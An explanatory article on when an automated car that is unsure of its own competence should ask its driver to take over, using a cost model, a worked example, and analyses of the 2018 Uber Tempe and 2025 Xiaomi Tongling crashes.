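# When an automated car should ask its driver to take over, if it is unsure of its own competence

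## What the car must decide, and how the costs compare

An automated car can drive itself only in some conditions, and it may reach its limits in thick fog, at a crash scene across two lanes, or when a radar sensor stops working. A takeover request is a signal, usually a sound and a dashboard message, that the driver must resume driving. If the car is certain to fail, it should make the request as soon as it can. The decision is harder when the car might fail but probably won't. An early request will then usually prove unnecessary, while a late one may leave the driver too little time. If the car makes no request, everyone on board depends on a system that has detected that it might fail.

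### Levels, requests and the alternatives to a request

Most of the vocabulary comes from *J3016* (2021) by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a person could drive). At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, while the driver must keep watching the road and correct the system's mistakes. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving inside its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. The driver may look away but must answer a takeover request. The newest edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), came out on 20 September. Its one-line description of Level 3 says that the car drives itself in certain set conditions, and a person has to drive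 once the car gives an alert or has plainly broken down.

Engineers call the signal to take over a "request to intervene", which SAE International's *Automated Driving*, an early summary of the levels, defines as a notification that the driver should "promptly begin or resume" driving. The UN rule for Level 3 cars calls it a "transition demand". The driver of a Level 3 car is called the "fallback-ready user". Connected Automated Driving's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, defines this as someone qualified and able to drive who is receptive to requests and to obvious breakdowns of the car. DDT stands for "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, watching and reacting. A receptive driver need not be attentive, so someone absorbed in a film can qualify, though someone asleep cannot.

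The levels describe the role the designer expects a person to play, which may differ from what the person does. In the 2026 edition, SAE International gives the example of a driver who neglects the road while cruise control is on but still counts as the driver under the levels. Designers of Level 2 systems therefore cannot assume that somebody is watching, so the question of when to alert the driver arises at Level 2 as well as Level 3.

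How much time the driver gets depends heavily on the level of automation. In its 2021 edition, SAE International gives the example of a Level 1 lane-keeping feature whose camera fails. The malfunction light comes on just as the feature switches off, so the driver gets no time. A Level 3 car that loses a radar sensor asks the driver to take over, slows down, and keeps driving for at least several seconds. Both failures lead to a disengagement, meaning any end of automated driving, whether the driver or the system initiates it.

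The notice, called the "time budget" in the literature, is the time between the takeover request and the moment when the driver has to act. The takeover time is how long a driver needs to make the first deliberate control input after the request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that researchers usually detect this input when the steering wheel turns by more than two degrees or the brake pedal goes down by more than 10%. Takeover times vary widely between drivers. Liang, Calvert and van Lint treat sufficient notice as the takeover time plus a buffer, since a driver who has only just begun to steer still has to get past the hazard.

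Designers can't freely choose how much notice a driver gets, because it equals the distance to the problem divided by the car's speed. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres a second, so the system must detect a problem nearly 280 metres away to give ten seconds' notice, and about 83 metres away to give three.

An unsure car can ask the driver to take over, drive on silently, give a preliminary warning, or perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. A preliminary warning, which some studies call a "monitoring request", tells the driver that the system is unsure and that they should watch the road, but does not demand a takeover. A minimal risk manoeuvre usually means slowing to a stop in or beside the car's lane. Stopping is not always possible or safe. SAE International points out that a Level 3 car may be able to do it only where there is a clear shoulder, and a stationary car in a live motorway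 lane is also a hazard.

The page that introduces the 2021 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) places systems that merely warn drivers about hazards outside the levels, because they don't change the driver's role. A preliminary warning at Level 2 fits that description, since it reminds drivers of a duty they already have. At Level 3, the warning does change the driver's role, because for a few seconds it removes the freedom to look away, which is the main thing a Level 3 system offers over a Level 2 one.

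The car can make two kinds of error. It can ask the driver to take over when the system would have coped (a false alarm), or it can fail without asking first (a missed failure). Missed failures tend to cause crashes that are then investigated. False alarms are much harder to count, because once the driver has taken over, nobody finds out what the system would have done.

### Where the doubt comes from

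The decision depends on p, the chance that the system fails if it drives on. SAE International explicitly describes its levels of driving automation as a taxonomy, not a safety standard, so they don't specify the value of p at which the car should ask the driver to take over. To choose that value, it helps to first understand why p is uncertain, because some doubts go away if the car waits a second and others don't.

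The most familiar kind of uncertainty comes from noisy sensing. Rain, glare and distance blur the measurements of ordinary objects. Even software trained on countless pedestrians may be unable to tell from 200 metres whether a grey shape at the roadside is a pedestrian or a bin. More measurements help. Each camera frame adds a little information, a second type of sensor may resolve the ambiguity, and the measurements get clearer as the car approaches. But while the car gathers them, the driver is left with less time to take over.

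Situations unlike the training data are harder to handle. A learned driving system gets its behaviour from recorded examples, and a lorry lying on its side with its white roof towards the camera may resemble none of them. Even with a perfect view, the system's output can be arbitrary, because nothing in training determined what it should be. The system can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Engineers can add a separate check that flags scenes outside the range of the training data, but how unusual a scene is is only loosely related to whether the system will fail, and many unusual scenes are harmless.

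The software that produces p may also be wrong, even in a familiar, clearly visible scene. Its estimates are well calibrated if they match how often the car fails. If it estimates a 1% chance of failure on a thousand occasions, the car should fail on about ten of them. Checking this is laborious for the small probabilities that matter on the road. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than an estimated 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 occasions with that estimate and no failures. Occasions when the driver took over don't count, because, as with false alarms, the tester can't tell whether the car would have failed.

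### The basic rule

Suppose for the moment that p is correct and that the car has one choice, to ask now or to stay silent for good. Four more quantities enter:

- C, the cost of a crash
- r, the cost of one request, in interruption and annoyance
- q, the chance that the driver takes over in time
- h, the chance that a driver who takes over crashes

We also assume that the car crashes if the system fails, unless the driver has already taken over, and that the system keeps driving if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over.

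Silence then costs pC on average. A request costs

r + qhC + (1 − q)pC.

The car pays r in every case. With probability q the driver takes over, and then crashes with probability h. With probability 1 − q nobody responds, and the car is back where it started, with its original chance p of crashing. Asking is better when this sum is smaller than pC, and a line of algebra reduces that condition to

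p > h + r/(qC).

The first term, h, usually matters most. When a crash is far worse than an irritating request, r/(qC) is tiny, and the rule is close to saying that the car should hand over if the system is more likely to crash than a person who has just looked up from a phone. By this arithmetic, a needless request does more harm by putting a briefly disoriented person in charge of a car that was probably doing fine than by causing the annoyance people tend to complain about.

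The chance q that the driver answers has little effect on the threshold for asking. An unanswered request leaves the danger as it was, so a driver who often fails to respond makes requests less useful without making them much more harmful. The gain from asking is q(p − h)C − r, and q scales the first term. If the car stops by itself when nobody answers, the cost of the stop replaces the term (1 − q)pC, which favours asking wherever stopping is safer than driving on.

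The car's rule extends an older one from pattern recognition. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that sorts items into classes should decline to classify one. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, a much later treatment, credits Chow with the cost-based version, in which the machine should abstain when the expected cost of its answer exceeds the cost of a rejection. The machine therefore rejects an item when the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold, and no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections. If the driver always responds and never crashes (q = 1 and h = 0), the car's condition reduces to Chow's, p > r/C.

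In Chow's problem, a rejected item can go to a competent clerk who has plenty of time. The car must hand over to a driver who may not respond, or may respond but then crash. Both risks grow as the seconds pass, so the model needs to include time.

### A worked example with two moments to ask

The following numbers are illustrative, not measured. Let r = 1 and C = 10,000, so that one crash is as bad as ten thousand interruptions. The car can ask with ten seconds' notice, when q = 0.9 and h = 0.002, or wait until three seconds remain, when q = 0.5 and h = 0.05. A driver given only three seconds does much worse on both measures, but by then the system can determine whether it will fail, and it issues a request only if it will.

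Asking now costs 1 + 0.9 × 0.002 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 10,000p, which comes to 19 + 1,000p. If the car waits, then with probability 1 − p nothing happens and the cost is zero. With probability p the failure is coming, and the late request costs 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,251, mostly because half of the drivers do not take over in time. Waiting therefore costs 5,251p.

| Policy | Expected cost | p = 0.001 | p = 0.003 | p = 0.01 |
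|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask now, ten seconds' notice | 19 + 1,000p | 20 | 22 | 29 |
| Wait, ask at three seconds only if failing | 5,251p | 5.3 | 15.8 | 52.5 |
| Never ask | 10,000p | 10 | 30 | 100 |

Asking now and waiting break even when 19 = 4,251p, which gives a p of about 0.0045. The car should therefore wait at p = 0.001 but ask now at p = 0.01, even though 99 of every 100 requests made at p = 0.01 would be false alarms.

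With these figures for ten seconds' notice, the basic rule puts the threshold at 0.002 + 1/9,000, or about 0.0021. The car in the middle column, with p = 0.003, is above that threshold, and asking now is better than never asking (22 against 30), but waiting is better than both. Because the car can ask later, when it knows more, the failure probability at which it should ask immediately more than doubles. A designer who compares asking only with never asking will therefore build a car that interrupts too often.

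These results rest on made-up numbers, but the break-even point is less sensitive to C than to h. Making the crash a hundred times worse, with C at 1,000,000, lowers the break-even point only from 0.0045 to 0.0042, because a costlier crash raises the expected cost of both the handover and the failure. Halving h at ten seconds, with C at its original value, lowers it to about 0.0024. For setting such a threshold in a real car, research on how safely people drive just after taking over would therefore be more useful than a more exact estimate of the cost of a crash.

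This comparison depends most on the assumption that, at three seconds, the system can tell whether it will fail. If it detects only 80% of its coming failures, and the rest occur without warning at the full cost of 10,000, waiting costs about 6,201p and the break-even point drops to roughly 0.0037. If it detects none of them, waiting is the same as never asking, and the break-even point returns to 0.0021. Whether the car should wait therefore depends on the source of its uncertainty. Noisy sensing mostly clears up on approach, so the car can reasonably wait. But if the scene is unlike anything in the training data, the system may be just as wrong three seconds before impact as it was at ten, and waiting would shorten the driver's warning with no benefit.

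The same calculation applies to a preliminary warning. The system issues the warning early and keeps driving. A warning costs less than a request and is meant to improve q and h if a late request becomes necessary. If it halved the cost of a late request, from 5,251 to about 2,626, it would be worth up to 2.6 units at p = 0.001, which is more than the cost of making a full request. At p = 0.01, a warning followed by a late request if needed would cost about 26 plus the cost of the warning itself, close to the 29 for asking at once. Experiments would have to show whether real drivers improve that much after a warning.

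### Doubt about p itself

So far p has been a single known number, but the car might only be able to estimate that it lies between 0.001 and 0.019. That uncertainty is not necessarily, by itself, a reason to be cautious and ask the driver to take over.

For a single choice with no further information, uncertainty about p does not change what the car should do. Each cost in the table is a linear function of p, so its average depends only on the average of p. If the car gives equal odds to p = 0.001 and p = 0.019, the average is 0.01, and the expected costs are 29, 52.5 and 100, the same as if it knew that p was 0.01. It should therefore ask now in either case.

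The spread matters once the car can learn more before it decides. A quick check, such as a few more camera frames or a comparison with the map, might reveal which of the two values is right. If p is 0.001, the car waits, at a cost of 5.3. If p is 0.019, the car asks, at a cost of 38. The average is about 21.6, compared with 29 for asking straight away, so the check lowers the expected cost by about 7.4 units. The whole gain comes from the half of cases where the car leaves the driver alone.

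A check is useful only if its result could change the car's decision. If p were equally likely to be 0.008 or 0.012, the average would again be 0.01, but both values are above the break-even point of 0.0045. The car would ask the driver to take over whatever the check revealed, so checking would waste time. A system therefore gains little from refining an estimate that is already far from the threshold.

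Checking also shortens the notice the driver gets, which the calculation has ignored so far. If h stays the same and the delay lowers only q, the chance that the driver responds to a later request, checking first is still better as long as q stays above about 0.81. Below that, the car does better to ask first and investigate afterwards. A check that takes three or four of the ten seconds could easily lower q from 0.9 to 0.81 or less.

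The check must also address the source of the doubt. Extra camera frames will distinguish a pedestrian from a bin, but they won't show whether the system can handle a strange scene, because the same network, with the same gap in its training, would process them all.

### What the model leaves out

The reasoning so far assumes that p is accurate, but it may be badly calibrated. Chow's rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when its probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class, tested on classifying remote-sensing images. A car might similarly use one threshold for a dry motorway and another for roadworks at night, though the analogy is loose because a car may have to decide while travelling at 100 km/h.

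In the example, underestimating p can do more harm than overestimating it. If the system estimates p at 0.01 when the true value is 0.001, it asks unnecessarily. Asking costs 20 and waiting would have cost 5.3, so the loss is about 15. With the estimate and true value swapped, the system waits at a cost of 52.5 when asking would have cost 29, a loss of about 23.5. An unnecessary early request costs at most 19 units more than waiting, however safe the car is, but waiting by mistake costs 4,251p − 19 more than asking, where p is the true value. At a true p of 0.05, that is nearly 194. A maker that doubts its system's calibration therefore has some reason to set a lower threshold.

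That reasoning treats each request as the only one the driver will ever get, but drivers remember earlier requests. Liang and colleagues cite a warning from earlier research that drivers may mistake early requests for false alarms, which becomes dangerous if they decide not to respond. Their review finds that outcomes improve once the notice exceeds the time the driver needs, then worsen when it becomes unnecessarily long. In the model, q depends partly on the car's past behaviour. If a run of needless requests lowers q at ten seconds from 0.9 to 0.7, the cost of asking at p = 0.01 rises from 29 to 45, and r leaves out the 16 extra units because it covers only the annoyance of the moment. Too few requests may also do harm, since a driver who has gone months without one could be slower to answer the next request that is necessary.

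## Tempe 2018: a test car that did not ask in time

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one paid operator behind the wheel. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report (HAR-19/03) of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

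Uber wanted to build a car that needed no human help on its mapped routes, which the NTSB classifies as Level 4. But during testing, the operator had the duties of a Level 2 driver, and Uber required her to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. She was instead streaming a television show on her phone.

### The last six seconds

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. After that, the system classified her using lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and the classification kept changing.

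| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Label | Predicted movement, and what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
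| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering round it is no longer possible, and the system recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
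| 0.02 | 63 | – | The operator turns the wheel, which ends automated driving |
| 0.7 after impact | 60 | – | The operator brakes |

The system used the labels to predict movement. It gave each recognised object a goal, such as following its lane, and combined that goal with the object's past positions. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded those positions. An unknown object had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the system predicted that she would either stay still or move along the adjacent lane.

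The test car's software never labelled the woman crossing the road a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. Despite this limitation, the software might have predicted her path from her measured speed if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian.

### Action suppression

After the system recognised the emergency, it took no evasive action for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because the system might brake or swerve violently in response to hazards that did not exist.

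After the one-second delay, the car braked as hard as those limits allowed if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to reduce the speed of an impact. The NTSB found that this increased the risk of testing on public roads.

Braking immediately would have helped, though perhaps less than early commentary suggested. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop*, the engineer Dr Humphreys estimated that the car could have slowed from 69 to 39 km/h in the last 1.3 seconds. Uber's limits ruled that out, because braking that can build up only at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Braking from the moment of recognition would have reduced the speed by only about 13 km/h, on top of the gentle slowing already under way for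 a planned turn. Herzberg would have had a better chance of surviving, but the car would still have hit her at about 50 km/h.

### How much notice the operator got

Accounts of the crash disagree about whether the car alerted the operator. The preliminary report, which Connecticut Public (2018) quoted two months after the crash, stated that "the system is not designed to alert the operator". IEEE Spectrum's November 2019 article *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the system as alerting her while it suppressed braking.

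According to the final report, the system gave no alert when action suppression began, 1.2 seconds before impact, but sounded one when suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, so neither version is right. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, gives the same time for the alert. Both reports rely on data recorded in the car, and they also correct two smaller details of the preliminary findings. Fortune (2018), reporting those findings, wrote that the system recognized the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact and that it labeled the pedestrian first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. The later timeline puts the recognition at 1.2 seconds and gives "vehicle" as the first label.

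The alert therefore gave the operator a fifth of a second's warning, in which the car travelled less than four metres. She had already looked up, about a second before impact, and she turned the wheel 0.18 seconds after the alert sounded. She was almost certainly reacting to what she saw, not to the sound.

The preliminary wording was too broad in another way, because the system could ask for help in some situations. It alerted the operator before the car left the mapped area and when a sensor failed. On the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, it announced that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But Uber had not given it a way to ask for help when it could not identify an object.

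The Volvo's factory safety system would have given more notice. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, the collision warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before. Even with no response from the driver, the car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. These results are optimistic because the simulations assumed ideal sensors. Uber's system switched Volvo's off while driving the car, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

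### Acting on the changing labels

The system had evidence of its own incompetence well before it recognised an emergency. Its label for a large object near its path had changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, and several more times by 2.7 seconds. Most of those labels had to be wrong, whatever the object was, and the system's predictions depended on them. A simple counter of label changes could have raised p, the estimated chance of failure, even if the system never identified Herzberg correctly. The count could also have shown that the system's confidence in its latest label deserved little weight.

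It is less clear whether a takeover request based on such a counter would have saved her. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully by about two seconds before the actual impact would have stopped in time. If the operator had again needed three seconds to respond, a request at 4.2 seconds would have led her to act at 1.2 seconds, too late by that calculation. A request at 5.2 seconds would have been just early enough, but by then the label had changed only once, between radar and lidar. A car that asked for help after every such disagreement might ask constantly. Still, an urgent alarm might have got a faster response than the earlier, routine one did, and even a late response could have reduced the impact speed.

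A preliminary warning requires less of the operator, who only has to look up. Simulator experiments have tested how drivers cope with failures that come without warning, and whether preliminary warnings help. In Tempe, the operator looked down six seconds before impact and kept her eyes down for five seconds, so a chime 3.8 seconds before impact would have sounded while she still had time to see Herzberg and brake.

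The car could also have slowed down without asking anyone. By rough arithmetic, gentle braking of 2 m/s² from 3.8 seconds before impact would have delayed its arrival by most of a second and cut its speed to below 40 km/h. The delay would have given Herzberg more time to walk clear, which is how the car missed her in the 17 successful runs of Volvo's simulation.

All of this is easier to see after a crash. Labels may also flicker for bushes, bins and parked vans that never enter the road. A single crash can't show how often that happens, and a designer would need the rate to estimate how many false alarms the counter would cause. Keeping an object's past positions when its label changes avoids this problem, and would have let the system detect her movement across the road without identifying her.

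### The case for the design

Uber had good reason to avoid unnecessary hard braking, which can injure a car's occupants and cause the car behind to run into it. Timothy Lee of the technology site Ars Technica, cited in Streetsblog California (2018), explained that more cautious software brakes hard unnecessarily more often. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the Uber. Some of those may have happened at red lights, so they are weak evidence about hard braking, but they do show that the risk of being hit from behind was real. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system still under development.

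The car also had an operator whose job was to watch. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks, including practice with dummies standing in for jaywalkers, and she had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Takeovers had also gone wrong before, as when an operator in one of the earlier incidents swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

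These arguments justify briefly delaying the brakes much better than they justify delaying the alert. A needless beep does not throw anyone forward or surprise the driver behind. Suppose that nine in ten of the emergencies the system detected were false. With the illustrative values used earlier (r = 1 and C = 10,000), an immediate alert would be worthwhile if it raised the operator's chance of preventing a real crash by a tenth of a percentage point. Needless beeps would change that conclusion only if they made later responses much worse. In this crash, the operator looked up almost as soon as suppression began, so the missing second of alert probably made little difference, and the lack of an alert before then did more harm.

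Under the cost rule, the expected cost of not asking the operator to take over is pC. Uber designed the car as if this cost were nearly zero, which makes sense only if the operator is almost always watching. On this trip, she looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. If a failure is equally likely at any moment and leaves no time to look up and react, the expected cost of not asking was at least a third of pC.

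### Who was at fault

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and doing too little to prevent automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

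The driving software is missing from that list. Visual Expert, a commentator's website, objects to the omission and argues that the system should have recognised that it was outside its operational design domain and asked for help sooner. The objection is fair for the formal causes, though the NTSB did criticise the software's handling of pedestrians and emergencies in its separate findings. The point about the domain is weaker, because Uber allowed testing on this mapped road, at night and at up to 72 km/h. The car was therefore inside the domain that Uber had set, and a check against those conditions would have found nothing wrong.

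Uber could have discovered that its operators weren't always watching. Each car had a camera facing the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan. In the autumn of 2017, after a new tablet made it easier to log events, it also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

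A second person might have noticed the phone, but the problem isn't limited to one careless employee. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at spotting a machine's failures as those failures become rarer, so improving the software makes a driver who gets no prompt a less reliable backup. The problem has since appeared in cars sold to the public. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two collisions in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at highway speed while running a system that leaves the driver responsible for watching the road.

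### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 40 km/h. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It also resolved the radar conflict, so Volvo's warning and automatic braking stayed on.

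After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking even when it could only soften an impact, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, from 5 to 20 m/s³. When Uber replayed the crash data through the new software, the system recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, so the result shows that they fixed this failure but not that the system would handle an unfamiliar one.

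Uber also told the NTSB that hard braking for false hazards had not increased since it removed action suppression. This suggests that better prediction can reduce false alarms enough to make the delay unnecessary. But the result is weak evidence that the delay was unnecessary at 72 km/h, because Uber had changed several things at once and was testing at little more than half the Tempe car's speed.

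## Tongling 2025: a warning seconds before impact

At about 10.44 p.m. on 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 struck a concrete barrier on a motorway near Tongling, in Anhui province, eastern China, and caught fire. The three university students on board, who were travelling to an exam, died. Xiaomi, an electronics company, had begun selling cars the year before. According to Caixin's *Deadly Crash Casts Shadow Over Xiaomi’s EV Ambitions* (2025), the company said that the car had been using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), its motorway assistance system, which is unrelated to Tesla's Autopilot. NOA steers, changes lanes and controls the speed, but it is only a Level 2 system. Unlike the Tempe test car, the SU7 was on general sale, and an ordinary motorist was driving it.

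### What the log records

Zhu's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* reproduces the summary of the car's log that Xiaomi published three days after the crash.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:27:17 | NOA starts, with the car at 116 km/h |
| 10:28:17 | Alert for mild distraction |
| 10:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 10:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead; the car begins to slow |
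| 10:44:25 | The driver takes control, with the wheel 22 degrees to the left and the brake pedal at 31% |
| 10:44:26 | Wheel 1 degree to the right, brake pedal at 38% |
| 10:44:26 to 10:44:28 | The car hits the barrier at an estimated 97 km/h |
| 10:44:28 | The automatic emergency call system triggers |

The figures for time, speed and pedal position before the impact come from Xiaomi alone. The company gave its data to the police, but a critic quoted in a Wenxuecity article (2025) objected that no independent body held the records and that the carmaker was therefore both player and referee. Xiaomi had not examined the wreck when it published the figures. The car's owner, who was engaged to one of the victims, doubted the company's account but confirmed the time when it had contacted him.

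Tongling set up a special investigation team, as Shen reported in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*, but it does not appear to have published any findings. The public in China usually cannot see accident reports, according to *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*, a Hindustan Times article about a different SU7 crash.

The two early alerts were about the driver's attention, not the system's uncertainty about the road. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports that the hands-off alert clears only when the driver grips the wheel firmly, so she had probably responded to it. The log summary shows no alerts for the next seven and a half minutes. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025), citing Xiaomi, describes her as slightly distracted, with her hands off the wheel for an unspecified part of the last eight minutes.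 The published log entries don't show what she was doing when the obstacle warning came.

### How far the car travelled, and how far it needed to stop

The log places the impact within a two-second window, so the warning came between two and four seconds before the crash. The log records only whole seconds, so the true range could be slightly wider. Most news reports gave two or three seconds. The difference matters a great deal for judging what the driver could have done.

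At 116 km/h, a car covers 32 metres a second. If the SU7 held that speed for one second, until the driver took over, and then slowed steadily to 97 km/h, the barrier was about 62 metres away for a warning two seconds before impact and 121 metres away for a warning four seconds before. With hard braking at 8 m/s², a reasonable assumption for a dry road, the car needed about 65 metres to stop from 116 km/h. A driver who took one second to start braking needed about 97 metres in all.

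The next table shows what hard braking would have achieved, depending on when it began. The 2.3 seconds in the last column is the average response time to an imminent alert, according to TechNode, which attributes the figure to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

| Warning to impact | Distance to barrier | Braking at the warning | Braking 1 second later | Braking 2.3 seconds later |
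|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62 m | Hits at 25 km/h | Hits at 86 km/h | Hits at 116 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 91 m | Stops | Hits at 34 km/h | Hits at 99 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 121 m | Stops | Stops | Hits at 61 km/h |

The driver took over about one second after the warning, much faster than that average. Zhu Xichan, a car safety professor at Tongji University quoted in xdplus.cn's *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), said that the warning came too late, but also that the driver had not braked fully. According to KrASIA, she pressed the brake pedal to 31%, well below the 60% that hard braking usually takes. Braking hard as soon as she took over would have stopped the car with more than 20 metres to spare if she had four seconds, but would have lowered the impact speed by only about 11 km/h if she had two. The public data therefore can't show whether harder braking would have prevented the crash.

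If she had three seconds, braking hard would not have prevented the impact but might have saved lives. In an earlier crash test at 64 km/h, a barrier struck only the outer quarter of the SU7's front. The car earned the top rating, and the dummies were unharmed. One expert told KrASIA that no car is built to withstand the same collision at 97 km/h.

She also seems to have tried to steer round the barrier. The roadworks diverted traffic into the opposite carriageway, which in China is on the left, and she turned left. Photographs show damage to the front passenger side, which suggests that the car had almost cleared the obstacle. A car that accelerates sideways at 4 m/s² moves two metres in one second and eight in two, so even another half-second might have been enough if the road on that side was open. But sharp steering at that speed can cause a skid, and hard braking uses up grip that the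 tyres need for turning.

The driver responded promptly to the warning, so in the cost model this crash counts towards h, the chance that a driver who takes over will crash. A carmaker that measured its warnings only by how often drivers responded would have counted this one as a success.

The car itself had the best chance of preventing the deaths. If it had braked hard when it issued the warning, it would have stopped in time or, if only two seconds were left, hit the barrier at about 25 km/h.

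### Why the warning came so late

The car, a standard SU7, had 11 cameras, one radar and 12 short-range ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar. Its automatic emergency braking (AEB), which works separately from NOA, was designed to detect cars, pedestrians and two-wheelers. Asked whether AEB had activated, Xiaomi replied that NOA had begun to slow the car and that AEB did not respond to traffic cones, water-filled barriers, rocks or animals (Zhang, 2025, *Xiaomi Auto Denies Claims 'Spontaneous Combustion' Caused Fire*). The impact speed suggests that AEB never braked.

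The reasons for the late warning are mostly inferred. The simplest explanation is that the car could not detect obstacles far enough ahead. An unnamed industry insider told KrASIA that camera systems of this type detect objects up to about 100 metres away on a motorway and become much less reliable beyond 60. A car travelling at 116 km/h covers those distances in 3.1 and 1.9 seconds, which is close to the range in the log. The system may therefore have warned the driver about as early as its sensors allowed.

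TechNode reports that Chinese government guidelines from September 2024 suggested at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver's takeover. A car at 116 km/h travels 322 metres in that time. A car that cannot detect a barrier until it is 100 metres away would have to drive at 36 km/h or slower to give ten seconds' warning. To warn earlier at motorway speed, it would need another source of information, such as a map that marks the closure, or signs and cones placed well before the barrier. Nobody has published evidence that this car had such a map or recognised any signs.

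Roadworks are also hard to interpret. The engineers KrASIA interviewed called stationary objects at long range a known weakness, made worse by poor visibility and unclear road layouts. A camera may pick up a shape well before the software can tell that it blocks the lane, especially at night. A later recall gives this explanation some support. In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 standard SU7s, more than a third of all those delivered, for a software update. According to Jiemian News' *Xiaomi recalls 116,887 SU7 EVs over highway assist safety risk*, it did so because some cars might not adequately recognise, warn about or handle "rare extreme scenarios" with motorway assistance on. The recall covers the model that crashed, but it does not establish what caused the crash.

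Xiaomi may also have set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. TechNode links AEB's limited list of objects to the risk of needless braking, and that risk is real. Wenxuecity's *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025) describes a professional tester who expected an assistance system to misjudge a road sign and kept his foot ready on the accelerator. When the car braked sharply, he overrode it at once and avoided a possible rear-end collision. But nobody outside Xiaomi knows what threshold NOA used for the obstacle warning, or whether it used the same one for slowing down. As in Tempe, the risk of needless braking does little to justify a late warning sound.

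### Tesla crashes in which Autopilot gave up control

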